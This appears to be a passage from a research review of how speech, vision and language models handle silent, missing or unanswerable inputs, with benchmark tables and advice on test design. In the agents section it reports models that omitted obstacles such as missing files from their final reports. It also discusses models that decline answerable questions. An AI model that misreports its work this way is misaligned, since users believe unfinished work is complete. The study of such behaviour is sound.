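| Answerable | Wrong answer | 0 |
| Answerable | "I don't know" | −1 |
| Unanswerable | "I don't know", with a correct account of what is missing | 1 |
| Unanswerable | "I don't know", with a wrong account | 0.3 |
| Unanswerable | Any answer | 0 |

The penalty in the third row stops the model from declining everything. Suppose the model estimates a probability *u* that a question is unanswerable, would explain the gap correctly, and has a 50% chance of being right if the question is answerable. Declining scores *u* − (1 − *u*) on average and answering scores 0.5(1 − *u*), so declining scores higher only if *u* is above 60%. Without the penalty, the threshold is 33%. As this predicts, "I don't know" responses rose when Liang and colleagues removed the penalty, from 68.1% to 82.4% on unanswerable questions and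 from 20.4% to 36.2% on answerable ones.

The table compares Abstain-R1 with other models on the study's main test of about 2,900 questions.

| Model | Unanswerable: "I don't know" | Answerable: "I don't know" | Answerable: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, the starting point | 9.4% | 18.8% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, five examples in the prompt | 59.2% | 23.2% | 50.4% |
| Abstain-R1 | 68.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% |
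| Same training without unanswerable questions | 4.4% | 0.5% | 67.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 56.9% | 11.5% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, five examples in the prompt | 66.2% | 15.0% | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.2% | 8.5% | 78.6% |

Abstain-R1 declined more unanswerable questions than models many times its size, but it also declined more answerable ones. The difference between the rates at which it declined unanswerable and answerable questions is about 48 points, compared with 45 for Qwen2.5-32B and 44 for DeepSeek-R1. By this rough measure, training made the small model about as good as the large ones at distinguishing the two kinds of question, and more likely to decline in general. Without retraining, Qwen2.5-32B reached a difference of 51 points when its prompt included five examples, only one of them unanswerable.

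Training on unanswerable questions looks to have done little harm when Abstain-R1 is compared with the starting model, since false abstention rose by less than 2 points and accuracy improved. The harm looks much larger when Abstain-R1 is compared with the version trained without those questions, which got 67.5% of the answerable questions right and declined almost none. Abstain-R1 was right on 71.9% of the answerable questions it attempted, against about 68% for the other version, but it lost accuracy overall by declining questions it might have got right.

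The version trained without unanswerable questions also declined fewer of them than the starting model. Similarly, s1.1 abstained less after its reasoning training, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B fabricated more after training only on valid images. Whisper's decoder stopped transcribing speech after training only on noise. In each case, the model came to treat nearly every input like the ones it had trained on.

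The jump from 9.4% to 68.1% probably overstates what Abstain-R1 learned. The test draws on the same datasets as the training examples, and Liang and colleagues used part of the test to choose which version of the model to keep after the first stage. Scores on two benchmarks that they didn't train on rose by about 10 points, from 30.0% to 40.1% on Abstain-QA and from 82.3% to 91.4% on SelfAware.

The apparent effect of size also depended on the test for the untrained Qwen2.5 models. From 3B to 7B to 32B, the share of unanswerable questions they declined rose from 9.4% to 47.2% to 56.9% on the main test, but fell from 82.3% to 71.2% to 62.7% on SelfAware. The SelfAware results cover only unanswerable questions, so the 3B model's high score may just mean that it declines many questions, whether or not they are answerable.

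## Surveys of frontier models and reports from deployed systems

Most people who give an AI model a silent recording or forget to attach a picture are using a commercial product. The companies that make the most capable ("frontier") models rarely publish how large these models are, so outsiders have to guess. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, suggested that it might be larger than Anthropic's earlier public models. It based this only on Fable 5 answering more factual questions correctly, because accuracy on such questions rises with size among models with published weights.

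Surveys of frontier models can show how common fabrication is and whether it is becoming rarer. But successive models differ in more than size, so a newer or stronger model is only a rough proxy for a larger one.

### Pictures that never arrived

In the mirage study by Asadi and colleagues, frontier models described missing images without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time on average. The models received 200 questions as text with no image attached, and GPT-5 judged whether each reply mentioned a missing image or expressed doubt.

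The models invented specific details. GPT-5 wrote a full report on a chest X-ray and found no acute abnormality. Gemini 3 Pro counted ninety-eight people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

For most models, the rate rose to 90–100% when the prompt included an instruction, common in image benchmarks, to base statements on the visual evidence. The companies' chat apps noticed the missing image more often than the same models did through APIs, but this advantage disappeared when the prompt included a line stating that there was one attachment. A hospital system that adds such a line automatically could therefore make a model less likely to notice that an upload has failed.

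Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose nonexistent medical images of five kinds, 200 times each. "Normal" was among the most common single answers, but diseases combined were much more common, and some of them, such as heart attacks and melanoma, would need urgent care. We would expect this skew if the model fills in the kind of image that usually comes with such a request, since people who ask for a diagnosis often have something wrong with them. The prompt falsely stated that an image was attached, and the test covers only one model, so the results don't show how often an ordinary failed upload would produce a false alarm.

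### High scores without images

When Asadi and colleagues removed the images from six benchmarks, four frontier models kept an average of 70–80% of their accuracy. This figure doesn't measure fabrication directly, because several of the prompts required the model to pick an option, so it could not decline without breaking an instruction. Guessing also earns points. On a yes/no test, a model that scores 70% with images would keep about 71% of its accuracy by guessing at random.

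The study gives the number of right answers without images for three of the benchmarks, so two generations of Gemini can be compared. The percentages without images come from those counts.

| Benchmark | Gemini 2.5 Pro, without → with images | Gemini 3 Pro, without → with images |
|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 44.9% → 63.5% | 32.1% → 68.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 49.2% → 65.9% | 37.9% → 77.8% |
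| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 49.6% → 68.0% | 44.6% → 81.0% |

Gemini 3 Pro, the newer model, did better with images and worse without them on all three benchmarks. Without images it kept only about half of its accuracy, well below the reported average. On the first two benchmarks, adding the images raised its score by more than it had scored without them, which contradicts the paper's statement that this never happened. The model may have relied more on the images, or it may have declined to answer more often when they were missing. Either would be an improvement, but the counts don't show which happened. Some newer chatbots had higher mirage rates than their predecessors.

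A small model can also score highly without seeing any images. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, with the images removed. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat the frontier models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence of whether a model of any size would notice a missing image.

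### Fourteen models on black and wrong images

Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, tested 14 models on images that were present but useless. Each question came in the same four versions as in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, one with a valid image and three with invalid ones. GPT-4o mini checked the replies for signs of uncertainty. The paper reports mirage rates of 57.3% to 75.0% of all cases, including the quarter with valid images, so a model that never expressed doubt would score 75.0%. Among invalid images only, the rates are 76% to 100%.

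The models also answered under a second prompt that made them classify the image as related, unrelated or blank. The table shows both results converted to shares of invalid images. The last column is an upper limit because the errors used to calculate it include cases where a model mixed up unrelated and blank images.

| Model | Free answer: invalid images answered without doubt | Classification: invalid images accepted | Classification: valid images rejected, at most |
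|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 98.3% | 9.6% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.2% | 18.0% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 98.1% | 13.2% | 6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 98.5% | 80.9% | 18% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.9% | 16.1% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.8% | 23.6% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 15.3% | 3% |

With free answers, size made almost no difference among the Qwen2.5-VL models. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* found much lower rates for the same three models, which fell from 45.0% to 28.1% as size increased. Both studies draw on 4,751 questions from ten domains, so the questions probably don't explain the gap. The prompts and judges differ, and a judge that checks only for uncertainty will count an honest description of a wrong image as a mirage. An effect of size is also hard to detect when nearly every reply counts as a failure.

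The models differ more under the classification prompt. The 7B Qwen model accepted the fewest invalid images, but it may have rejected up to 31% of valid ones. The 72B model accepted slightly more invalid images and rejected at most 6% of valid ones, which suggests it is better at telling them apart. Gemma 3 4B accepted most invalid images even when it had to classify them. A 7-billion-parameter model can therefore do this task about as well as some frontier models, but being told to check doesn't help every small model.

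Without the classification prompt, only Claude Opus 4.8 expressed doubt about more than a tenth of invalid images. It is somewhat uncertain which Claude and GPT versions produced these results, because the paper's table of answer quality lists Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 instead. The survey leaves out Qwen3-VL, whose 32B version refused almost every question about a black image in Hong and Quan's test.

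A filter outside the chatbot reduced the differences between models. Miah and colleagues used a separate image-text model to score how well each image matched its question, and blocked the answer if the score was low. The filter let through 10% of invalid images with every chatbot, and its other errors imply that it also blocked up to 36% of valid ones. When chest X-ray questions were paired with the wrong chest X-ray, its score did no better than chance, so moving the check outside the model doesn't solve the problem of images that are wrong but similar.

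### Blurred labels in charts

In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026) blurred single labels in charts from research papers and asked eight models what the labels were. For one label, "Academic Funding", GPT-5.2 answered "Customer Support", which appears nowhere in the figure.

The main test used 228 charts in which the label could not be inferred from anything else. GPT-5.2 reported an unreadable label in 8% of cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 71%, and no other model exceeded 19%. Yet GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro described intact charts almost equally well, scoring 91.6 and 90.2 out of 100, so better vision is unlikely to explain the difference.

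GPT-5.2 acknowledged gaps more often when it described a whole chart, mentioning the unreadable label in 23% of its descriptions. A direct question apparently made it more likely to commit to an answer. The instruction to answer directly had a similar effect on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, though GPT-5.2's two tasks differ in more than the pressure to answer.

The study also tested three sizes of Qwen3-VL. The 8B and 30B models each admitted the gap in 7% of cases, and the 235B model in 15%. The increase is probably not due to chance, given the number of charts, but it is small next to the 63-point difference between GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two larger Qwen models also use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so their total size overstates how much computation each token takes.

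Oamen and colleagues also blurred labels that a reader could work out from the rest of the chart, such as a number in a regular sequence. When Gemini 3.1 Pro answered questions about these labels, it was right 66% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2. The published scores don't show how often Gemini declined to infer these labels, so part of its advantage on unreadable labels may come from being more cautious overall.

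### Removing the right answer

A multiple-choice test can measure caution and discrimination separately. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) wrote 194 questions based on Arctic research papers, each with four possible answers and a fifth option, "I abstain from answering". One version included the right answer among the four, and a second version replaced it with another wrong answer. A model that notices that the right answer is missing should abstain much more often on the second version.

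Eight models answered each version three times. The last column, calculated from the study's accuracy and abstention figures, shows roughly how often a model picked the right answer when it was available.

| Model | Abstained, right answer available | Abstained, right answer removed | Increase, in points | Picked the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.5 | 52% |
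| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | 1.9 | 58% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% | 2.6 | 57% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 3.9 | 56% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 10.8 | 44% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | 6.2 | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | 2.5 | 30% |
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 11.1 | 34% |

The models abstained between 0% and 63% of the time when the right answer was available, and removing that answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. The increase was statistically significant only for Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra. ChatGPT Astra's high abstention rate therefore mostly reflects caution. If the test had included only questions with the right answer removed, ChatGPT Astra would have appeared to recognize 74% of the missing answers.

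Ignorance explains only part of the weak response. A model that doesn't know the right answer can't tell when that answer has been removed, and abstaining from such a question is sensible, even though Wilcox and colleagues count it as a false abstention. But when ChatGPT Astra answered with the right option available, it was right about nine times in ten, and these correct answers covered about 34% of all questions. If it had abstained whenever the right option was removed from those questions, its abstention rate would have risen by about 34 points, but it rose by 11. For about two-thirds of the answers it had apparently known, it picked a wrong one instead.

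ChatGPT 5.6 Terra hardly ever abstained, although it had picked the right answer on about half of the questions. Some of those answers were probably lucky guesses. Abstaining here also requires recognizing that all four options are wrong, which is harder than choosing the most plausible one. Kadavath and colleagues found the same difficulty in 2022, when their largest model chose "none of the above" too rarely.

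If Anthropic's more expensive models are larger, Claude's results tentatively suggest that larger models are better at telling whether a right answer is available. From Sonnet to Opus to Fable, abstention falls when the right answer is available, and removing that answer raises abstention by 2.5, 6.2 and 10.8 points, respectively. However, the confidence intervals overlap, and Anthropic may have tuned the three models differently. No expert checked the questions either, so some of the supposedly wrong answers may be defensible.

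### Facts the models haven't learned

Artificial Analysis's own test, AA-Omniscience, covers factual questions that have answers but that a model may not know. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, medicine and programming. A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and declining scores zero. The test's "hallucination rate" is

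wrong answers ÷ all responses that were not fully correct

This rate measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know, not the share of all answers that are wrong. All the questions are answerable, so the results are relevant to the partial-knowledge account rather than to empty inputs.

Size predicts accuracy on the test better than it predicts caution. When Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025, it found that larger models knew more but weren't always more reliable. Llama 3.1 405B had a better overall score than larger versions of Kimi K2 because its hallucination rate was only 51%. Claude 4.5 Haiku, the smallest model in Anthropic's range, had the lowest rate, at 26% or 28% (the article gives both). Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.1 Opus were at 48%. A model that often declines to answer can more easily reach a low rate, so Haiku's lead doesn't mean that it was better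 at judging what it knew.

The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro answered more questions correctly than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but that both had a hallucination rate of 88%. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised test from October 2026, lists much lower rates for the next numbered generation, with 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The revision removed questions that most models could answer, so the scores are not exactly comparable. But those questions contributed few wrong answers, so removing them is unlikely to explain a drop of 77 points.

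Claude moved the other way between two versions released less than three months apart. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of questions correctly, up from 65.4% for Fable 5, while its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. For every 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gave about 24 wrong answers and Fable 5 gave about 22. The overall scores were level because the two extra right answers cancelled out the two extra wrong ones.

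On the revised test, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and an overall score of 46, which implies about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best overall score, 54, which together with its hallucination rate implies about 59 right answers and 5 wrong ones. Carbon gave fewer right answers than Fable but guessed far less often. Argon guessed even less, but it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, because it was not among the top three overall.

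These results also depend on the form of the test. Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of Artificial Analysis's questions but abstained on 36% of the Arctic questions that had a right answer. The Arctic questions may be harder, and each one lists abstention as an option. A model's readiness to answer on one test is therefore a poor guide to its readiness on another, even when its version and size stay the same.

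### Invented speech in real recordings

Deployed speech recognizers mostly receive recordings of people talking, with silence in between. In *Careless Whisper*, the best-known study of such recordings, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) sent 13,140 short interview clips to OpenAI's Whisper service in April and May 2023. Some speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and the rest were a control group.

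About 1.4% of Whisper's transcripts contained phrases or whole sentences that no one had said. After one speaker mentioned bread and peanut butter, Whisper added an instruction to combine softened butter in a large mixing bowl. The researchers judged 38% of the transcripts with invented text harmful because they contained violence, false claims about people or health, or text that imitated an authority, such as a newscaster or a website.

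This rate is far below the 61.9% that Zolkepli measured for Whisper large-v3 on room tone, mainly because nearly all of these clips contain speech. It is also probably too low. Koenecke and colleagues ran each clip twice and checked only the transcripts that differed, so they missed any invented text that was the same both times.

Silence seems to be part of the cause. Clips from speakers with aphasia contained no voice for 41% of their length on average, compared with 15% in the control group. The hallucination rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the control group. In a statistical model that also accounts for age, word count and other differences, that increase in silence raises the odds of a hallucination by about 28%. Pauses are not the only trigger, since ten extra spoken words raise the odds by about 75%.

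When Koenecke and colleagues reran the 187 affected clips in December 2023, only 12 still produced hallucinations. Whisper's hallucinations varied from run to run, so some clips would have produced none by chance. But 83% of these clips' transcripts from the original two runs had contained hallucinations, so chance can't explain a drop to 6%. The researchers credit updates that OpenAI made to Whisper in late November. They also ran the clips through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI and found no comparable hallucinations. That comparison favors the other services, because the clips were selected for Whisper's failures, and the other services' failures, if any, would probably occur on different clips.

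Chirp, one of the Google models in that comparison, seems to be better at rejecting sound without speech than its successor, Chirp 2. The GDELT Project, which monitors news media around the world, compared the two on television broadcasts over six months. *Comparing GCP's Chirp & Chirp 2 ASR Models* reports that Chirp correctly skipped musical interludes, while Chirp 2 often filled them with repeated phrases. In a three-minute clip from Belarusian television, Chirp 2 wrote the Russian for "I can't" dozens of times over music, then resumed transcribing the narration.

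The comparison describes only this example in detail and gives no overall rates, so it can't show how often Chirp 2 fails. But it shows that a newer recognizer can lose an ability its predecessor had. Google may have changed the model's size, design or training data between versions, and the broadcasts don't show which change caused the problem.

### Agents that don't report a missing file

AI agents, which use files and software to carry out tasks, may find that an input they need is missing. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its two new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

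Unlike a model asked to describe a picture that never arrived, an agent that tries to open a missing file normally gets an error message in its text input. If the final report leaves out that the file was missing, the user may think the work is complete, even if the agent invented nothing. OpenAI found that adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions, which suggests that the models could report the obstacles but didn't do so reliably by default.

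## How to design tests that include empty inputs

### What an average hides

Suppose a test has 1,000 recordings, 50 of them without speech. A small recognizer correctly transcribes 900 of the 950 recordings with speech and returns an empty transcript for 35 of the 50 without it. A large recognizer correctly transcribes 930 and returns an empty transcript for 10. The overall score rises from 93.5% to 94.0% with the large recognizer, while accuracy on the recordings without speech falls from 70% to 20%.

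At these rates, the large model does better overall only if fewer than about 6% of the recordings are silent. Many speech collections contain very little audio that would expose the problem. Zolkepli searched for obvious Whisper failures and found one in 8,000 clips of carefully read speech, four in 8,000 clips from parliaments, and failures in more than half of the clips of uncut YouTube audio.

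Word error rate is undefined for a single silent recording because it has no reference words. Researchers can pool recordings and divide all the errors by all the reference words, but this can also hide the fabrications. If each valid recording in the example has ten words and each fabrication is "thank you", the small model's 15 fabrications add 0.3 percentage points to its word error rate and the large model's 40 add 0.8. The large model would still score better overall if its error rate on ordinary speech were more than 0.5 points lower.

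Long fabrications distort the pooled rate in the other direction. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) added noises before and after short spoken sentences. Whisper large-v3's word error rate was 104.8%, but they detected hallucinations in only 21.3% of the recordings. A setting that skips long silences lowered the share of recordings with hallucinations by about a third, to 14.6%, and the word error rate by more than half, to 39.8%. The word error rate evidently depended heavily on the length of the worst transcripts. Counting the silent recordings that produce text avoids both problems.

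### Scoring both errors

A count of fabrications alone would favor a mute model, like the Whisper decoder that Wang and colleagues retrained on noise, so a test needs a way to combine the rates for empty and valid inputs. Signal detection theory provides one:

*d′* = *z*(share of empty inputs declined) − *z*(share of valid inputs declined)

The function *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The theory assumes that the model gets some amount of evidence from each input that the input is empty, and declines when that evidence passes a threshold. *d′* is the distance between the average evidence from empty inputs and the average from valid ones, so it is zero for a model that declines both equally often.

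A model that declines 70% of empty inputs and 5% of valid ones has a *d′* of 2.17. A model that declines 90% of empty inputs and 30% of valid ones has a *d′* of 1.81. The second model scores higher on empty inputs alone, but it is worse at distinguishing them from valid ones.

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the same theory to when language models should act, also defines the threshold, called the criterion, as minus half the sum of the two *z* values. The criterion is 0.56 for the first model, which tends not to decline, and −0.38 for the second, which declines readily.

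The choice of measure can change how models rank. Abstain-R1, the small model retrained to say "I don't know", comes out slightly ahead of Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-R1 when the abstention rate on answerable questions is subtracted from the rate on unanswerable ones. *d′* reverses the order, with 1.30 for Abstain-R1, 1.37 for Qwen2.5-32B and 1.43 for DeepSeek-R1. It gives more weight to differences near 0% and 100%, which helps DeepSeek-R1 because that model declined only 8.5% of answerable questions. Reporting both rates lets readers decide how much weight to give each kind of error.

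A rate of exactly 0% or 100% makes *z* infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, uses a common correction that adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total. But the highest possible score then depends on the size of the test. A perfect model gets 4.67 with 50 inputs of each kind and 6.58 with 1,000, so models should be compared on tests of the same size.

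The main advantage of *d′* for a study of scale is that it should depend less on the prompt than either rate does. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested this on language models' judgments about texts. In the 14 comparisons where no rate was near its limit, prompt changes meant to bias the answers shifted the criterion every time but changed *d′* reliably in only three. Across all 72 comparisons, though, *d′* changed detectably in 28, so it isn't completely independent of the prompt.

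Developers also seem to set different thresholds. *AgentAbstain* (2026) calculated the threshold and *d′* for AI agents given both tasks they should carry out and tasks they should not. Google's models leaned toward acting and Anthropic's were close to neutral, while *d′* varied within and across companies. A test with only tasks to refuse could not have separated differences in threshold from differences in *d′*.

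If researchers can read a model's probabilities, they can avoid choosing a threshold. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) measured how strongly models leaned toward answering or abstaining just before they replied, and scored how well this separated answerable from unanswerable inputs. Within each model family, larger models generally separated them better. This is modest evidence that, in text, models get better at telling the two apart as they get larger, which a fabrication rate alone wouldn't show. On average, though, the models leaned toward answering 27% of the unanswerable inputs.

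### What counts as output

Three studies of Whisper large-v3 on audio without speech report very different fabrication rates, partly because they count different things as output.

| Study | Audio | What counts as a fabrication | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barański and colleagues | 301,317 clips, mostly from AudioSet | Text with letters or numbers | 40.3% |
| Zolkepli | 42 clips of room tone | Text with words | 61.9% |
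| Zolkepli | The same 42 clips | Any output, even a full stop | 100% |
| Wang and colleagues | 8,732 city sounds | Any output | 99.97% |

Only Zolkepli's two figures isolate the effect of the counting rule. The rule can't explain all of the gap between Barański's and Wang's figures, because Whisper wrote "so" for more than half of the city sounds, which would count under either rule. The audio also differs, and the settings may too. Barański and colleagues set Whisper's language to English and left most other settings at their defaults, which would include the filter that discards some text from silent windows.

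A counting rule can also favor the method under test. Barański and colleagues proposed deleting repetition loops and any phrase on a list of Whisper's common hallucinations. This reduced detected hallucinations in the recordings of speech and noise to 0.0%, but they counted only loops and phrases on that same list. Removing the noise beforehand with a separate speech detector left the rate at 0.2% but gave a much lower word error rate (8.0% against 17.1%).

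The simplest remedy is to publish the raw transcripts and report both how often the model outputs anything and how often it outputs words. A lone full stop does little harm to a reader, but it could affect software that treats any text as speech.

### Clip length and decoding

Changing a clip's length also changes how much of Whisper's 30-second window is padding. Barański and colleagues cut or extended 200 recordings to fixed lengths. The hallucination rate was 52.1% at 1 second, 11.6% at 10 seconds, 27.4% at 20 seconds and 62.3% at 30 seconds. At each length, fewer than a third of the hallucinations matched what Whisper had written for the original recording.

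Ten seconds isn't a safe length in general. In another experiment, on 8,272 ten-second clips from AudioSet, the rates for different kinds of sound average about 41%, so the choice of recordings, or the cutting itself, must also matter. A comparison of model sizes needs the same clips at several lengths, because one model could look better at 10 seconds and worse at 30.

The result also depends on whether Whisper picks the best token at each step or keeps several candidate transcripts (beam search). In recordings with noise added before or after the speech but not over it, detected hallucinations rose from 19.5% with one candidate to 28.2% with five. That increase of 8.7 percentage points is nearly as large as the difference between large-v3 and turbo in Zolkepli's test of non-speech sounds. If two studies use different numbers of candidates, readers could easily mistake the effect of that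 setting for an effect of model size.

### Prompts that press for an answer

For chatbots, the wording of the request is part of the test. *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) introduced Ghost-100, a set of 800 synthetic images in which the requested name, time or object is unreadable or absent. Each image comes with five increasingly forceful prompts. For a badge, the mildest asks whether the name is clearly visible, and the strongest orders the model to give the name immediately, without refusal or explanation.

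Testing with a single prompt would have missed how differently the models respond to stronger prompts. The fabrication rate rose from 23.1% with the mildest prompt to 41.8% with the strongest for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and from 38.6% to 63.8% for DeepSeek-VL-7B. InternVL2.5-8B stayed at about 14% throughout. Gemma 4 E4B rose from 1.5% with the mildest prompt to 13.5% at the middle level, then fell to 0.1% at the strongest.

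Jiang and colleagues vary the task as well as the tone of their prompts, although they describe tone as the only thing that changes. The mildest badge prompt needs only a yes or no, while the others ask for a transcription. In the object tests, the two strongest prompts tell the model to answer "present" if it is uncertain. A model that answers "present" may be following that instruction, so its answer doesn't necessarily show that it failed to notice the object was absent.

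The benchmark also has no readable badges or visible objects, so a model that always refuses would score perfectly. Gemma's near-zero rate under the strongest prompt could come from better recognition or from a habit of refusing forceful requests. Jiang and colleagues included 83 of the 800 images in the main results even though they failed an automated check of the design. Some averages also differ between the paper's text and table, with 3.4% and 14.4% given for InternVL2.5-8B.

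Adding a legible version of each image and testing it with all five prompts would fix the benchmark's largest gap. The results would then show whether pressure makes models worse at recognizing whether the requested information is present, or only more likely to answer.

### The same question with and without its evidence

In a paired test, researchers match each valid input with a copy that has the evidence removed. Both versions have the same wording, subject and difficulty, so a model can't tell them apart by the philosophical tone that unanswerable questions tend to have. Researchers used this design in the Arctic science test, where they removed the correct option from each question.

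Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, asked vision-language models about objects in photographs, then repeated the questions with the image removed, partly blacked out or mixed with noise. In one version of the test, the models could also answer "unknown". The table shows how often three sizes of Qwen3-VL gave that answer.

| Qwen3-VL | Original image | No image | 75% blacked out | 75% noise |
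|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| 8B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 32B | 1% | 0% | 5% | 81% |

The largest model would seem to have a huge advantage if the test used only noise, and size would seem to make no difference if it used only missing images. The first column shows that the 32B model doesn't reach 81% by always answering "unknown". The low rates in the blacked-out column are harder to interpret, because the object may still be visible in the remaining quarter of the image.

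Lan and colleagues also replaced the object they were asking about with something else. The 4B model still identified the original object as present in 27% of cases, the 8B model in 34% and the 32B model in 35%. The largest model was much better at expressing uncertainty about a noisy image but no better at detecting a substitution.

Pairs can also reveal changes too small to alter the answer. Lan and colleagues recorded log *p*(yes) − log *p*(no), which measures how much more probable "yes" is than "no". A model may answer "yes" to both versions even though this number drops sharply, which means that removing the evidence affected the model, but not enough to change its answer.

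### Comparing sizes question by question

Two models with the same score can fail on different questions. *On the Limits of Scale* therefore counts flips, which are questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. It tested 19 vision-language models from four families on 29,386 questions, grouped by subject or skill. A group counts as a case of inverse scaling if it has at least 20 questions and the flips favor the smaller model by at least five. 375 of 10,434 comparisons met these criteria.

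Many of these cases could be due to luck. On questions about autonomous driving, for example, Qwen3-VL's 2B model won 13 flips against the 4B model and lost 8. If the two models were equally good, each flip would be like a coin toss, and the smaller model would do at least that well about 19% of the time. Of the 375 cases, 133 had a probability below 5% by this calculation.

Even 133 cases are weak evidence without a correction for the number of comparisons. If the models in every pair were equally good, up to about 520 of the 10,434 comparisons would fall below the 5% threshold by chance. After a correction that limits the expected share of false findings, the larger model was worse in 16 comparisons and better in 2,478.

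Tests of empty inputs also risk finding differences that are due to chance. Comparing every pair among five model sizes on six kinds of empty input takes 60 comparisons. If size had no effect, about three of these would still look significant at the 5% level. A study that reports only the most striking pair could therefore suggest inverse scaling where there is none.

*On the Limits of Scale* doesn't test models on empty inputs. Its questions come with valid images and have right answers, and the multiple-choice prompts ask for just the letter of an option. A flip therefore shows that one model solved a problem that the other didn't. Researchers could count flips on silent clips in the same way, by comparing how often only the smaller model returns no text with how often only the larger one does. They would also need to count flips on valid speech, because a smaller model that returns no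 text more often in general would do better on silent clips even if it were no better at recognizing silence.

### Removing questions that don't need the image

Because models can answer many benchmark questions without the images, Asadi and colleagues propose a filter called B-Clean. They run every model in the comparison without images, delete each question that at least one model gets right, and test the models with images on the rest. With three frontier models, this left 23% to 26% of the questions in three benchmarks. The ranking of the models changed on two of the benchmarks.

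The prompt must not tell models that the image is missing or ask them to guess. GPT-5.1 generally scored lower when it was told that the image was missing and asked for a best guess than when the image was left out without comment. A filter that uses such prompts would therefore miss many questions that models can answer from the text alone.

B-Clean also deletes some good questions because models guess the answers by chance. With five options, a random guess is right 20% of the time, so at least one of three independent guessers would be right on 49% of questions, even if every question required the image. All three models guessed wrong on every remaining question, so a model that ignored the image and repeated its earlier answers would score zero, well below chance. This may help explain why GPT-5.1's accuracy on microscopy questions fell from 61.5% to 15.4%.

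Asadi and colleagues warn that the cleaned scores are only valid for comparing the models used in the filtering. A study of scale would have to include all model sizes in the same filtering, and adding another size later would change the questions. The filter also tests whether models use a valid image, not whether they notice a missing one. The deleted questions are still useful for testing whether models notice, since a model that guesses the right answer has still failed to mention that the image is missing.

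### Stating the cost of a wrong answer

To stop tests from rewarding guesses, Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a stated threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the probability of being right is *p*, the average score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

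which is positive only if *p* is above *t*. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points, so a model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering. AA-Omniscience, which deducts one point for a wrong answer, corresponds to a threshold of 50%.

This rule removes the reward for guessing, but it can't replace separate rates for empty and valid inputs. "I don't know" earns zero whether the question is unanswerable or the model doesn't know the answer, so a model that declines everything scores zero on both empty and valid inputs.

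Models may also fail to follow the threshold. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on factual questions. At a 75% threshold, telling the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Without it, raising the threshold slightly lowered abstention, although it should have raised it.

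A high abstention rate under a stated threshold doesn't show that a model is weighing its confidence. Moon recommends also reporting whether decisions respond to the threshold and which questions the model answers. Comparing model sizes this way means running every model at several thresholds with the same wording. A larger model might score better simply because it follows the scoring instruction more closely.

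### A minimum design for a study of scale

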